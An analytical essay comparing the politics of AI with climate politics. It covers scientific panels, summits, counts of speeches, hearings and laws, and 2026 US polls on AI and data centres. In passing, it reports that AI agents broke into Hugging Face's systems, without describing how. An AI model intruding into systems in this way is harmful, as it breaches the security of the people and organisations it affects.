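Those dates show that climate politics began while scientists were still settling important questions. *From Science to Politics* (Mou and Yuan, 2026) instead describes a gradual path in which scientists reached a consensus on the climate and politicians responded to it. It argues that AI is following the same path faster, and it recommends a global agreement and an international body like the one for climate. AI may not have reached the stage the paper describes, however. The paper sees a broad consensus on the risks and on the need for countries to manage them together, but *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) found "a complete void on consensus formation" about AI policy. Both can be right, because people can agree that AI needs rules without agreeing on which ones.

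The IPCC was the obvious model for a scientific body on AI. Governments help choose the questions it examines, review its drafts and approve its summaries, while scientists assess the evidence. A full cycle of reports takes six to seven years, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. If the complexity of tasks AI can complete doubled every seven months, it would increase more than a thousandfold in six years. An AI report on that schedule would describe systems no longer in use.

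Government involvement can also stall the work. According to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026), governments meeting in Addis Ababa in October 2026 failed for the sixth time in a row to agree on when the IPCC should publish its next reports. One group of countries wants all three main reports in time for a UN review of climate action in 2028. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia are among the most vocal supporters of waiting until after that review to publish the reports on climate impacts and on cutting emissions. The governments also failed to agree on a budget.

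The bodies that assess AI publish faster than those that assess climate change. Britain published the first International AI Safety Report in January 2025, with contributions from 96 experts, and a second edition followed about a year later. The UN panel first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report that July. In September it published a brief on the Hugging Face breach, within months of the event. The panel's members serve in a personal capacity, and the UN does not review or approve their findings.

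This independence was contentious. Before joining the Council on Foreign Relations, Tony Oweke represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. Oweke reports that those countries wanted governments to have some link to the panel, while richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Nearly everyone wanted to keep technology companies at a distance, yet four of the panel's 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies. Governments also left the panel's working procedures vague because they could not agree on them. The panel's short briefs, which are its quickest publications, get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports and are therefore more likely to contain mistakes.

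Critics have also questioned the panel's neutrality. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argues that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who design and train the systems, and that this apparently neutral wording could make companies harder to hold responsible. The IPCC has an easier task when it reports emissions, because carbon dioxide already has an agreed definition.

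A fast, independent panel can speed up recognition of a problem, but it has no power over what parliaments do next, so it isn't clear that it will shorten political delay. Governments that have approved an IPCC summary find it awkward to reject it later, whereas they can welcome a report from the UN panel and then ignore it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* warns that by the time the evidence on AI is clear, it may be too late to act on it. This is the Collingridge dilemma again, and better reports can only partly solve it. At the launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026).

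### Climate conferences and AI summits

Climate negotiators meet every year under the 1992 UN climate convention, which nearly every country has joined. The AI summits are not held under a treaty. Britain hosted the first, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, followed by South Korea in May 2024, France in February 2025 and India in February 2026. The British meeting was called the AI Safety Summit, the French one the AI Action Summit and the Indian one the AI Impact Summit.

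The summits' new name reflected their changed subject. Perlo recalls that the early summits brought together a few dozen countries to discuss safety. The Paris summit had global representation and also covered energy, water and less widely spoken languages. The United States and Britain did not sign its declaration, and Perlo found much of the discussion hostile to regulation. Broader participation made the summits more like the climate conferences, but it also left less time for advanced AI. This is consistent with Hilgartner and Bosk's idea of carrying capacity, because a two-day summit can cover only a limited number of issues.

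Climate negotiators agreed binding targets at Kyoto in 1997, two years after their first conference. The AI summits had produced no binding limits on AI more than two years after the first one, at Bletchley Park. But this comparison makes climate diplomacy look faster than it was, because the climate conferences started with a treaty already in force and followed more than two decades of diplomacy that began in Stockholm in 1972. Kyoto also did not stop global emissions from rising. It took 21 annual conferences to reach the Paris Agreement, whose targets for cutting emissions are not binding.

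The Ethics Centre, an Australian organisation, contrasts the large global response to climate change with the handful of underfunded national institutes that work on loss of control over AI. The contrast is real, but climate institutions have had about forty years to grow. The UN has begun to build AI institutions closer to those for climate. It held the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026 and plans another in New York in May 2027, with a report from the scientific panel before each.

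Meetings of this kind may still achieve little in ordinary times. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress on global rules may become politically possible only after a crisis. The Hugging Face breach came a few months later and led to a UN brief but no treaty. This is weak evidence against that argument, because the breach was much less serious than the crisis Chatham House had in mind.

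### How useful the comparison is

A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum with a background in climate work accepted many of the parallels in Schwab's article *What AI governance can learn from climate* but saw few "actionable implications". The reader thought the parallels mostly showed how hard it is to act wisely when a problem is fast, uncertain and politicised. This complaint is reasonable, since most of the parallels do point towards a longer delay.

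Schwab replied with three proposals. Governments could legally require models to pass tests for dangerous capabilities before release. They could write treaties that penalise countries for leaving, for example by limiting their access to members' markets. Campaigners for AI rules could work through organisations that legislators already trust, including climate groups, instead of building their own.

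The proposals are practical, but Schwab takes the first two largely from the Montreal Protocol on ozone, which suggests that climate change may be the wrong model. *The AI Risk Spectrum* also presents the ozone treaty as a better model, partly because the treaty offered poorer countries financial help. Unlike CFCs, AI has no obvious substitute, and Schwab concedes that AI changes too fast for regulators to set capability tests easily. Trade restrictions might transfer better, because customs officers can stop a shipment of advanced chips as they could a shipment of CFCs, although they can't stop someone from using a foreign model over the internet.

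Resources draws more modest lessons from energy policy. It recommends that companies planning data centres consult nearby towns and share the gains with them, as some solar developers have learned to do. It also recommends that governments put part of the profits from AI into a permanent fund, as Norway and Alaska did with oil money, and prepare wage insurance and retraining before layoffs begin. This advice is useful for handling the economic effects of AI but less so for controlling the most capable systems. For those, the article calls on Congress to write clear rules but doesn't specify what they should contain. It also acknowledges that many good climate policies, such as carbon prices, are still "resting on bookshelves" in the United States.

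A more serious objection is that the climate comparison can encourage too much patience. Around 2023, Second Thoughts advised people worried about AI to "play the long game", because the serious risks would come later and there was still time to prepare. Decades of patience did help make clean energy cheap. But three years later, AI agents had broken into a real company's systems and the UN panel was warning that safeguards could not keep up, so planning for a campaign as long as the one on climate change would have been a mistake.

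Using several comparisons at once can reduce this risk. GCRI's *Lessons for Artificial Intelligence from Other Global Risks* draws on biotechnology, nuclear weapons and asteroids as well as global warming. Some climate lessons also apply regardless of how fast a problem develops. Second Thoughts points out that many well-designed details of the American climate law of 2022 came from organisations that had spent years developing policies and getting to know legislators and their staff. An AI group can start building those relationships before it knows what the law should require.

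## Counts of speeches, hearings, laws and news stories about AI

The history of climate policy can suggest how long the political delay over AI might last. Measuring the delay so far requires data on AI politics itself, and researchers have counted speeches, hearing witnesses, laws and news stories about AI. Several of these counts rose quickly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but AI is still a small part of political debate.

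### Speeches in 33 parliaments

Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, collected 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. The countries include the United States, Germany, Japan, Kenya and Chile. The sample isn't random because it includes only parliaments whose official records identify individual speeches, and China and South Korea are missing. Most of the speeches come from full sittings of lower houses, which leaves out committee work.

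To study how parties talk about AI and work, they first searched for speeches containing terms related to AI, automation and algorithms in many languages, which returned 19,411 speeches. They kept the search broad because they could discard irrelevant speeches later but could not recover ones they had missed. They then used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro model to check whether each speaker connected AI with jobs, wages, skills or control over workers, or more loosely with matters such as productivity. That left 5,317 speeches. They also used the model to label whether the speaker described AI as a threat, an opportunity or both, and what the speaker wanted done about it. They did not give the model the speaker's party.

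To check the model, a person coded 538 of the speeches for whether they were about AI and work, and the model's labels matched the person's 97.8% of the time. On another 190 speeches, chosen to be difficult, the model's labels matched a second person's 85.8% of the time. These error rates are too low to explain the large differences between parties.

The broad search gives the best overall measure of attention. It matched 1.06% of all speeches in 2023 and 1.70% in the first four months of 2026, a rise of 60% in about three years. On METR's trend, the length of task AI can complete would double about five times in three years. The two rates can't be compared directly, because a share of debate can't keep doubling, but AI remained a small share of parliamentary debate as it improved. The 1.70% probably overstates attention to AI, since it includes speeches about automation in general.

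Much of the growth came from speeches about work. The share of AI speeches connected with work rose from 18.0% to 33.8%. Multiplying this share by AI's share of all speeches shows that speeches on AI and work rose from about 0.19% of all speeches to 0.57%, while other speeches about AI rose from about 0.87% to 1.13%. This slower-growing group would include most speeches about losing control of advanced AI, along with any about deepfakes or military drones. Chueri and Törnberg did not sort it by subject, so their study gives only a rough upper limit for safety, which can't have taken up more of the debate than AI as a whole.

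The 5,317 speeches on AI and work proposed four kinds of response.

| Response | Share of mentions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Enablement and investment | 55.2% | Help for firms that adopt AI, infrastructure, national AI strategies |
| Regulation and restriction | 21.8% | Safeguards, limits on surveillance, a say for workers, moratoria |
| Training | 20.6% | Retraining, lifelong learning |
| Compensation | 2.3% | Unemployment insurance, shorter working hours, basic income |

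More than half of the proposals would therefore help AI spread. This complicates any measure of decision lag, because a parliament could debate AI every week, mostly about how to get more of it, without getting closer to regulating it. The largest theme among the calls for regulation, at 36.1%, was copyright and protection for the media and creative workers, so even these calls were often not about the dangers of the technology.

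Speakers rarely mentioned compensation, even though job losses dominated their discussion of threats. Chueri and Törnberg suggest that too few people have lost out to AI so far to form a political constituency. If so, the harmed minority that Downs thought typical of such problems has hardly appeared yet.

Parties gave AI and work similar amounts of attention but described AI's effects very differently. About nine in ten radical-left speeches that took a clear view called AI a threat to work. Liberal, conservative, Christian democratic and radical-right parties called it an opportunity in 80–86% of such speeches and a threat in about a third (a speech could do both). Social democrats mentioned threat and opportunity about equally, and greens leaned towards threat. The radical right's enthusiasm is surprising because earlier studies found that workers at risk from automation are more likely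 to support radical-right parties. Politicians from these parties mostly talked about competitiveness and national strength.

Only the radical left called for regulation more often than for investment. Greens split evenly between the two, and social democrats favoured investment on balance. Parties in government were more likely than opposition parties to call AI an opportunity, even after Chueri and Törnberg allowed for country, year and type of party. Ministers have a national strategy to defend, so holding office may change how a party talks about AI, although the study can't show that it does. Either way, the politicians who most want limits on AI are less often in a position to impose them, which would tend to lengthen the decision lag.

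### AI and the environment in parliament

Whether 1.70% is a lot depends on what other subjects get. Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues measured how European parliaments divided their attention among 21 policy topics from 2017 to 2022. An even split would give each topic just under 5%. In most parliaments, the economy, government operations and health got a lot of attention, while culture, foreign trade and public lands got little. The environment is in neither group, so 3 or 4% is a reasonable guess for its share, about twice the share for AI.

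The real gap is probably wider, because Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues gave each speech a single main topic, whereas the 1.70% includes speeches that may mention AI only once. Their method would usually classify a speech mainly about AI as technology, a category that also includes broadcasting, telephones and space programmes. But the environment category covers much more than climate change, including drinking water, waste and hunting. Climate change alone accounted for 0.62% of newspaper articles in Schäfer's count for 1996 to 2010. AI may therefore get about as much attention as climate change did in those years, though shares of speeches and articles are only loosely comparable.

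Institutions also help keep the environment on the political agenda. Most governments have an environment minister, who has to answer questions in parliament whether or not the subject is in the news. Few have a minister for AI, so political attention to AI is more likely to fall if public interest does.

### Witnesses before Congress

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 18 witnesses at AI-related hearings in the US Congress in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025. The number rose sevenfold in the year after ChatGPT appeared.

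The share of witnesses from industry also rose, from 13% in the Congress of 2017–2018 to 37% in the one that began in 2025, while the share from government fell from 35% to 10% and the share from universities fell from 26% to 15%. The 2017–2018 shares are based on few people, as only five witnesses appeared in 2017. Stanford HAI calls industry the largest group, but its chart shows "other" witnesses, including those from civil society groups and nonprofits, at 38%, a difference of about one person among 102 witnesses.

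Companies know the most about their own models, so legislators have good reason to invite them to testify. But a committee that hears from fewer academics and officials has fewer people who can check what the companies tell it. Witness shares only measure who testified, so finding out whether companies got the laws they wanted would require lobbying records.

Most hearings covered different subjects from those that dominated parliamentary speeches. From 2017 to 2025, 113 witnesses testified on AI governance in general and 74 on national security and defence. In the House of Representatives, 15 witnesses testified on education and work and 49 on national security. Stanford HAI has no separate category for the dangers of the most capable systems, so testimony about those dangers could be under general governance, national security or the rights of users.

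### Laws and regulations

Stanford HAI found that G20 members passed no AI-related laws in 2016 and 11 in 2025. The United States passed the most from 2016 to 2025, with 25, followed by South Korea with 17, but Congress had passed no major AI law by early 2026. The U.S. total can be high without a major law because a narrow law counts the same as a comprehensive one, and Stanford HAI warns that the number of laws doesn't measure their significance. The count can also be too low, because a large bill with several AI provisions counts only once.

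Counts of national laws also miss much of the rule-making outside the United States. China has only one law in the count, although in March 2025 its regulators issued mandatory rules for labelling AI-generated content. The ranking has no entry for the European Union, whose AI Act began to ban some uses of AI in February 2025 and to impose duties on developers of general-purpose models that August. Ranking governments by this count would put the United States far ahead of both, though many people regard them as stricter.

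Stanford HAI changed its method after the 2025 edition and now charts only G20 countries. Anyone who compares one year's figure from an older edition with the next year's from the new one may therefore see a rise or fall that never happened.

American states have passed far more AI laws than Congress. They passed fewer than 10 in 2020 and a record 150 in 2025, including 20 in California. This fits Baumgartner and Jones's expectation that campaigners who fail in one institution will try another. Stanford HAI counts only state laws whose final text contains the term "artificial intelligence", so it misses any that refer only to "automated decision systems". Some state laws restrict regulators rather than companies. For example, Montana's 2025 "right to compute" law limits the state's power to regulate the private use of computers, including AI tools.

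The same problem is worse for the count of federal regulations, which rose from 1 in 2016 to 58 in 2025. The count includes presidential orders, and the White House issued 28 of the 58. One directed agencies to suspend or undo measures taken under President Biden's order on AI safety. Another set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The 58 also include a rule on exports of chips and models, but the Trump administration rescinded that rule in May. The high count in 2025 is poor evidence that the government was catching up with the technology, since some of the new regulations were meant to remove or prevent rules.

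### Who leads the debate in newspapers and online

Newspapers can show who raises a subject before legislators take it up. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) searched the opinion pages of leading Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023 for "AI" and "artificial intelligence". The search found 318 articles, but when the researchers read them, only 74 were really about AI, and the other three-quarters mentioned it in passing. The proportion may differ for parliamentary speeches, but any count based on words alone is likely to include many passing mentions.

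Academics wrote 31 of the 74 articles, people from companies 15 and politicians 14. The number of articles rose sharply from January 2023, mainly because of articles about short-term risks, such as racial bias in the facial recognition that police use. Eleven articles dealt with long-term risks, including human extinction, and politicians wrote none of them. Of the politicians' articles, nine did not make risk a central argument and three discussed short-term risks. (The published breakdown leaves two unaccounted for.)

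This was a change for Sweden, where voters tended to follow their parties in the debates about computers and robots in the 1980s and 1990s, according to earlier research that Bruinsma and colleagues cite. Politicians may have been quiet in 2023 because the European Union was already writing the main law, or because they had no settled position on AI. They may also have been discussing it in parliament, which a study of opinion pages would not cover.

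A few active people can make a debate look broader than it is. One mathematician wrote four of the eleven articles on long-term risk. Similarly, Senator Whitehouse gave a large share of Senate Democrats' climate speeches. None of the eleven articles was by a computer scientist, which probably made it easier for cautious politicians to avoid the subject.

Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, tested whether politicians in the United States respond when academics and the press raise an issue first. The data, from 2017 to 2019, were 4.9 million public tweets tagged "#AI", 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles. Schiff used keyword lists to identify three frames: innovation, ethics, and competition with other countries. A message could contain more than one frame.

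Public attention to AI predicted attention in Congress. In a week when the number of public tweets was one standard deviation higher, members of Congress posted about 22% more tweets about AI than their average of 6.7 a week. The effect of Congress's tweets on the public's was only about 2%. The public's effect on Congress was 20% for tweets about innovation, 13% for ethics and 4% for competition, but the last two were not statistically significant.

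Schiff concludes that the public has no special role in drawing legislators' attention to the ethics of AI. However, members of Congress posted only about two tweets a week on the subject, so a real effect of 13% would be hard to detect. People who tag their tweets "#AI" are also an unusual sample of the public, and many of them probably work in technology. An outside event could also have prompted the public and legislators to tweet in the same week, which would look like influence.

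The same data suggest that legislators noticed ethical problems without much prompting from the public. Ethics rose from almost none of Congress's AI tweets in early 2017 to about half by the end of 2019, but only from 5–6% to 8% of the public's. Competition also grew from almost nothing to about a quarter of Congress's AI tweets. Politicians evidently took these concerns from somewhere other than public tweets, perhaps from experts, campaigners or the press. The recognition lag for the dangers of advanced AI could therefore end before most voters care about them, though members of Congress would then have less electoral reason to pass a law.

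### Recent counts of AI news

Recent studies of AI news use larger collections of articles. *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative*, for example, covers 20,581 headlines from August 2024 to July 2025, about 56 a day. Determining whether AI was crowding out other subjects would also require a count of the headlines on all of them.

The choice of search terms also affects the counts. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) draws on 12,385 articles about AI risks from 105 news sites in six countries, with 64.5% of the articles from the United States. Its search terms include "driverless car", "virtual reality" and "weapons system", so many of the articles may have nothing to do with the most capable models. *Estimating data center water use* (2026) has one of the most up-to-date series, covering stories about data centres and water from 2016 to June 2026. The series comes with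 a caution that the news database may have changed which publications it includes. If so, part of any increase would come from a larger database rather than from more interest.

*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) avoids some of these problems by measuring the share of articles in one newspaper, the *Wall Street Journal*, that deal with AI risks. Publishing more articles would not by itself raise the figure. The share was low before 2016, and the study describes the topic as prominent and persistent from then until the end of 2025. The *Journal* writes for investors, however, and many of the risks it covers are risks to companies.

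According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, three leading newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil covered AI more critically between June 2020 and September 2023 than people had assumed.

### Whether attention to AI follows Downs's cycle

The number of witnesses before Congress comes closest to the decline Downs expected. It was 22% lower in 2025 than at its 2023 peak, but still more than five times the 2022 figure. Speeches in the 33 parliaments were still becoming more frequent in early 2026, and states passed more AI laws in 2025 than in any previous year. The state laws are not strong evidence against Downs, because he expected governments to keep working on a problem after public interest had peaked.

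Three years is a short time to test the theory. Coverage of climate change had one peak around 2007 to 2009 and a higher one in 2021, so a count that covered only the first three years of a rise could have missed the fall that followed. The parliamentary series also begins in 2023, after ChatGPT's release, so it can't show how sudden the first rise was.

A bigger difficulty is that Downs described attention to problems, while much of what politicians say about AI presents it as an opportunity. Suppose that 1% of speeches in 2023 mentioned AI, half with alarm and half with enthusiasm. If alarmed speeches fell to 0.3% by 2026 while enthusiastic ones rose to 1.4%, the total would grow from 1% to 1.7% even though alarm had risen and faded as Downs predicted. The published figures neither show that this happened nor rule it out. A yearly count of speeches that describe AI as a danger would be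 a much better test.

Hilgartner and Bosk's theory fits the speeches somewhat better. AI stayed on the agenda while the share of the debate about work nearly doubled, which is the kind of redefinition they expected. Their central claim, that subjects compete for public attention, remains untested for AI.

Counts of political texts may soon become less informative. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026) estimates that by 2026 more than 15% of British parliamentary motions and 9% of Swedish ones contained at least one paragraph written by AI. When a motion takes only a few minutes to produce, the number of motions on a subject is weaker evidence that anyone cares about it. Speaking time is still limited, so the share of speeches on a subject should remain a more reliable measure.

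The main gap in the data on the most capable systems is that few counts separate their dangers from other AI topics. The Swedish study is an exception, as 11 of its 74 articles are about long-term risk. But its data end in October 2023, just before the first AI summit, held at Bletchley Park, and almost three years before AI agents broke into Hugging Face.

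## Opinion polls on AI: how worried people are and how much it affects their vote

In American polls from 2026, most people worried about AI and supported rules for it, but very few put it ahead of other issues when they voted. The share who did depends a good deal on how the pollster asked. These results fit poorly with both the view that politicians say little about AI because voters don't care about it and the view that politicians have missed what voters want.

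### Three ways to ask what matters

Open questions let people answer in their own words instead of choosing from a list, which shows what is already on their minds. The pollster then sorts the replies into categories. Pew Research Center's *Economic issues are top of mind for voters in the midterms* (2026) used this method in the July survey in which AI fell short of 4%.

In a rating question, the pollster asks how important each issue is, one at a time, so people can call every issue important, and many do. Pew surveyed 3,917 registered voters from 28 September to 4 October and found that majorities rated each of six issues very important to their vote, from the economy at 84% to foreign policy at 57% (Kiley, Shepard and colleagues, 2026, *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged*).

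In June, the polling firm Echelon Insights (2026) asked voters to choose the biggest issue facing the country from 16 options, and then the second biggest. Each of these forced-choice questions allowed only one answer, so one issue could gain only at the expense of the others.

The table compares poll results from the summer and autumn of 2026. The Gallup and AP-NORC figures come from EconoTimes, the Reuters/Ipsos figures from *Factbox-Nine things on US voters’ minds ahead of midterm elections* (Lange, 2026), and the NBC figures from Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026).

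| Type of question | Poll | AI or data centres | Another issue in the same poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Pew Research Center, 6–12 July | AI: under 4% | Economy: 29% |
| Rating | Gallup, 1–19 October | Data centre construction "extremely important": 30% | Iran: 47% |
| Rating | Reuters/Ipsos, 29 October–2 November | Limiting data centres "very" or "most" important: 42% | Keeping transgender girls and women out of women's sports: 38% |
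| Several answers allowed | AP-NORC, 8–12 October | AI: 35% | Economy: 85% |
| Forced choice | Echelon Insights, June | AI: 1% | Cost of living: 29% |
| Forced choice | NBC News, October | AI data centres: 3% | Cost of living came first |

The type of question explains much of this range, although some pollsters asked about AI and others about data centres. Reuters/Ipsos used two types of question in one poll of 1,765 adults. Among registered voters, 42% gave limits on data centres a high rating, and 48% chose the cost of living as the top issue for deciding their vote. These figures can't be compared directly, because only the second question made respondents choose between issues.

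The labels on a rating scale also affect poll results. *Key Issues Shaping American Voters' Choices* (Khatib, 2026) reports that 50% of registered voters called the economy "extremely important", compared with the 84% who called it "very important" in Pew's survey. The article then describes Pew's 84% as "extremely important", which makes voters' concern look more intense than Pew found.

Forced choices have their own weakness, because issues overlap. Reason points out that voters' main worry about data centres is higher electricity prices, so someone angry about data centres may well choose "cost of living". Forced choices also hide issues that many people rank second, but only 4% of voters in the June poll ranked AI first or second. The same question produced 3% in an April poll from the news outlet Puck (2026) and 4% in its May poll (Puck, 2026).

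Researchers have not settled on one question format. Hare and Lupton (2024), in *Priority Voting*, used both ratings and rankings to study how much weight American voters give to each issue.

Pollsters were slow to list AI among the issues voters could choose. Echelon Insights (2025) did not include it among the 15 options it gave voters in December 2025. Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026), a poll of 1,500 likely voters in competitive districts, first included AI in May 2026, when 1% chose it as the top priority for Congress. These series therefore can't show how AI's rank changed after ChatGPT appeared. YouGov's *Most important issues facing the US* goes back further, but its method changed in June 2025. Before then, people rated each issue and chose only among those they had rated equally important. Now they choose from the full list, so a shift around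 that date may reflect the new format.

### The midterm elections

*The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, health care and the war with Iran led voters' priorities in Gallup's October poll. Data centre construction was 17 points behind the war.

In exit polls, more than half of voters said AI data centres were a major factor in their vote, though not the most important one, according to CBS News. Reason magazine treats this kind of result as evidence that 2026 was a data centre election, but Brent Buchanan's figure for AI in the same election was 1%. Both figures can be right, because a voter could call data centres a major factor and say the same about prices, Trump and the war.

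It is harder to tell whether data centres changed anyone's vote. In CBS News (2026) exit polls, Ohioans who opposed a data centre in their community voted for Sherrod Brown, the Democrat who won the Senate race. But Democrats were already more likely to dislike data centres, so the same pattern would appear even if nobody had switched parties. Most Republicans nationally also opposed having one nearby, and they still voted mainly for Republicans. Reason adds that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. It suggests that Republican candidates had also turned against data centres, leaving Democrats less to campaign on. Democrats in difficult races may also have been more willing to raise the subject.

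Polls disagreed about which party voters trusted on AI. Rothschild's *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (2026) reports that a New York Times/Siena poll in September gave Republicans a small lead. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, published a week later, found a significant Democratic lead. After the election, the campaign group Climate Power released a Hart Research poll that put Democrats 21 points ahead among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). However, that poll concerned data centres, and Climate Power had an interest in the result.

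The simplest explanation is that many voters had not linked AI to either party. In July, 51% of adults told Pew Research Center that they agreed with neither party on AI policy. That could change quickly if party leaders took opposite sides, since cues from politicians were among the strongest influences on Americans' concern about climate change.

### How AI outranked climate change

Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reported that AI had become more important to most voters than climate change, guns or abortion. The finding came from Blue Rose Research, a firm that tests political messages for Democrats. The firm's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026) ranks AI 29th of 39 issues but says it rose the most in the past year.

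Blue Rose used maxdiff, a method in which people see small sets of issues, sometimes only two at a time, and choose the most important in each set. The pollster combines many of these choices into a full ranking. An issue can rank high even if hardly anyone puts it first. Suppose that 97 of 100 voters rank the cost of living first, AI second and climate change third, while the other three put climate change first and AI last. A poll that asks only for the top issue would show climate change at 3% and AI at zero, although 97 of the 100 voters would choose AI over climate change in a direct comparison.

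The forced-choice polls support only part of the Blue Rose finding. When first and second choices are combined, AI led abortion by 4% to 2% in Echelon Insights' June poll and led gun rights by the same margin in Puck's May poll. But the environment and climate change tied with AI in May and led it by 6% to 4% in June. Gaps this small could be due to chance, so the polls don't establish whether AI or climate change ranks higher.

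AI's high position relative to these issues is also weak evidence of its overall importance, because 28 issues still ranked above it. According to Gizmodo, AI had even passed petrol prices, but that lead may not have lasted until November, since fuel prices surged after the war with Iran began in February.

### Worry about AI and support for rules

Pew has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The share who were more concerned jumped from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and was still 50% in 2025. Worry stayed high after 2023, although Downs would expect a decline, but it did not keep rising as the models improved.

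Many people also think AI is developing too quickly. In a January 2026 Blue Rose survey of 8,559 people, 57% said AI was moving too fast and only 2% said it was moving too slowly. In a September poll by a different pollster, half of voters considered it too fast (Gold, 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*). Because the pollsters were different, the lower figure doesn't show that people had become less worried.

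Support for rules is broader still. Quinnipiac University polled 1,202 adults in late September and found that 91% considered guardrails on AI important, and 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development. Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) also reports that 71% preferred candidates who supported stricter guardrails. A Reuters/Ipsos poll in October found that most voters wanted new regulations and thought the Trump administration and Congress took the risks too lightly, as quoted in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026). In the Rasmussen poll, nearly two-thirds of voters wanted the government to regulate AI. Rasmussen's figure may be lower than Quinnipiac's partly because "government regulation" makes people think of officials and costs, while few people object to "guardrails".

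Answers about AI can also change a lot with the wording. When Blue Rose asked about AI's long-term impact on society, 18% of people were optimistic and 39% pessimistic. On a similar question about its "future development", 44% were optimistic and 41% pessimistic. In another Blue Rose survey, 56% were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job in the next year because of AI, but only 52% were concerned about such a job loss for any reason. Job loss for any reason includes job loss because of AI, so it should concern at least as many people. Mentioning AI seems to have made people more anxious by itself.

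Many people also know little about the companies involved. Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026) found that 79% of Americans surveyed in December 2025 had not heard enough about Anthropic to have an opinion of it. Such figures are a reason to treat a 91% result as general unease more than a considered demand for a particular law.

When Blue Rose asked what the government should prioritise, 58% of people chose helping workers who lose their jobs to AI, even if that limited companies' profits, while 20% chose incentives for companies to innovate. By contrast, the parliamentary speeches that Chueri and Törnberg counted contained far more proposals for investment than for compensation. The comparison is rough because Blue Rose polled only Americans, but it suggests that more speeches about AI would not necessarily bring politicians closer to what voters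 want.

### Data centres as a local cost

Public opinion on AI is most likely to affect politicians over data centres. In Pew's survey before the midterms, 61% of voters disliked elected officials who supported building data centres in their area, and only 8% liked them. Among Republican voters, the figures were 44% and 14%, so Republican politicians who backed a local data centre also risked losing more support than they gained.

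Opposition to local AI data centres was broad well before the election. In a Gallup poll published in May, seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, and 48% of all Americans were strongly opposed (Jones, 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*). In Quinnipiac's September poll, 72% were against one in their community and 21% were in favour. Pew is the better source for the trend because it compared its own results over time. It found that Americans' views of data centres became more negative between January and September (Kennedy, 2026, *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative*).

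Many people formed these opinions without knowing much about data centres. Kennedy notes that many were still unsure about or unfamiliar with them, and CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* (2026) found in June that few people claimed to know a lot. In Blue Rose's slides from March, 43% had heard nothing about data centres being planned or built in their community. A local campaign, or a company offering cheaper electricity, could therefore still change some minds.

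Blue Rose also showed people random pairs of concerns and asked which was worse. They chose higher utility bills 64% of the time, more often than any other concern, and the lack of long-term jobs to offset those lost to AI 58% of the time. People supported a nearby data centre by 53% to 28% if it ran mainly on wind or solar power, but opposed it by 47% to 31% if it ran on coal or gas. Blue Rose did this research for a climate campaign, which had reason to welcome that result. Still, concern about AI's effect on the environment grew over the year to September 2026, according to an AP-NORC poll described in PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026).

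Both data centres would run the same AI models, so much of the opposition must be about something other than AI's abilities. A government could address many of these objections by making companies pay for clean power, without regulating the most capable systems. Polls on data centres are therefore good evidence of pressure on governors and town councils, but weak evidence that voters will reward a member of Congress who works on AI safety.

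### The same gap for climate change

As with AI, far more people care about climate change than put it first when voting. In February 2026, 2% of likely voters chose it as the most important issue for their vote, according to Rasmussen Reports' *Midterms 2026* (2026). Verasight's *Voter priorities before 2026* (September 2025) reports that when people could choose several issues, 43.7% of 1,000 adults said they considered climate and the environment when voting. The corresponding figures for AI are 1 to 3% and 35%, though the polls differ in date and wording.

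Congress can still pass a law despite this gap, as it did with the 2022 climate law in a year when inflation dominated politics. But if few voters consider a law a top priority, later legislators risk little by weakening it. In 2025, Congress ended or phased out many of the law's clean-energy tax credits.

Congressional staff seem to know that AI is a low priority for voters. In an April 2026 survey, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior staff which three issues would matter most to voters in the midterms. Only 6% included AI or data centres, while 93% included inflation and the cost of living. Republican and Democratic staff gave almost the same answer on AI. Their answers are close to the results of forced-choice polls from that spring, so better information about public opinion would probably not have made Congress act sooner. However, the survey was about voters'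 priorities, and staff who expect no electoral reward for working on AI may still think it is dangerous.

### Europe and Asia

Americans are unusually worried about AI. In a Pew survey of 25 countries in 2025, half of adults in the United States and Italy were more concerned than excited about it, compared with a median of 34% across all the countries and 16% in South Korea. In the same survey, 89% of Indians trusted their own government to regulate AI, but 44% of Americans did. Distrust could make worry less likely to lead to legislation, since people who fear AI may not expect their government to handle it well.

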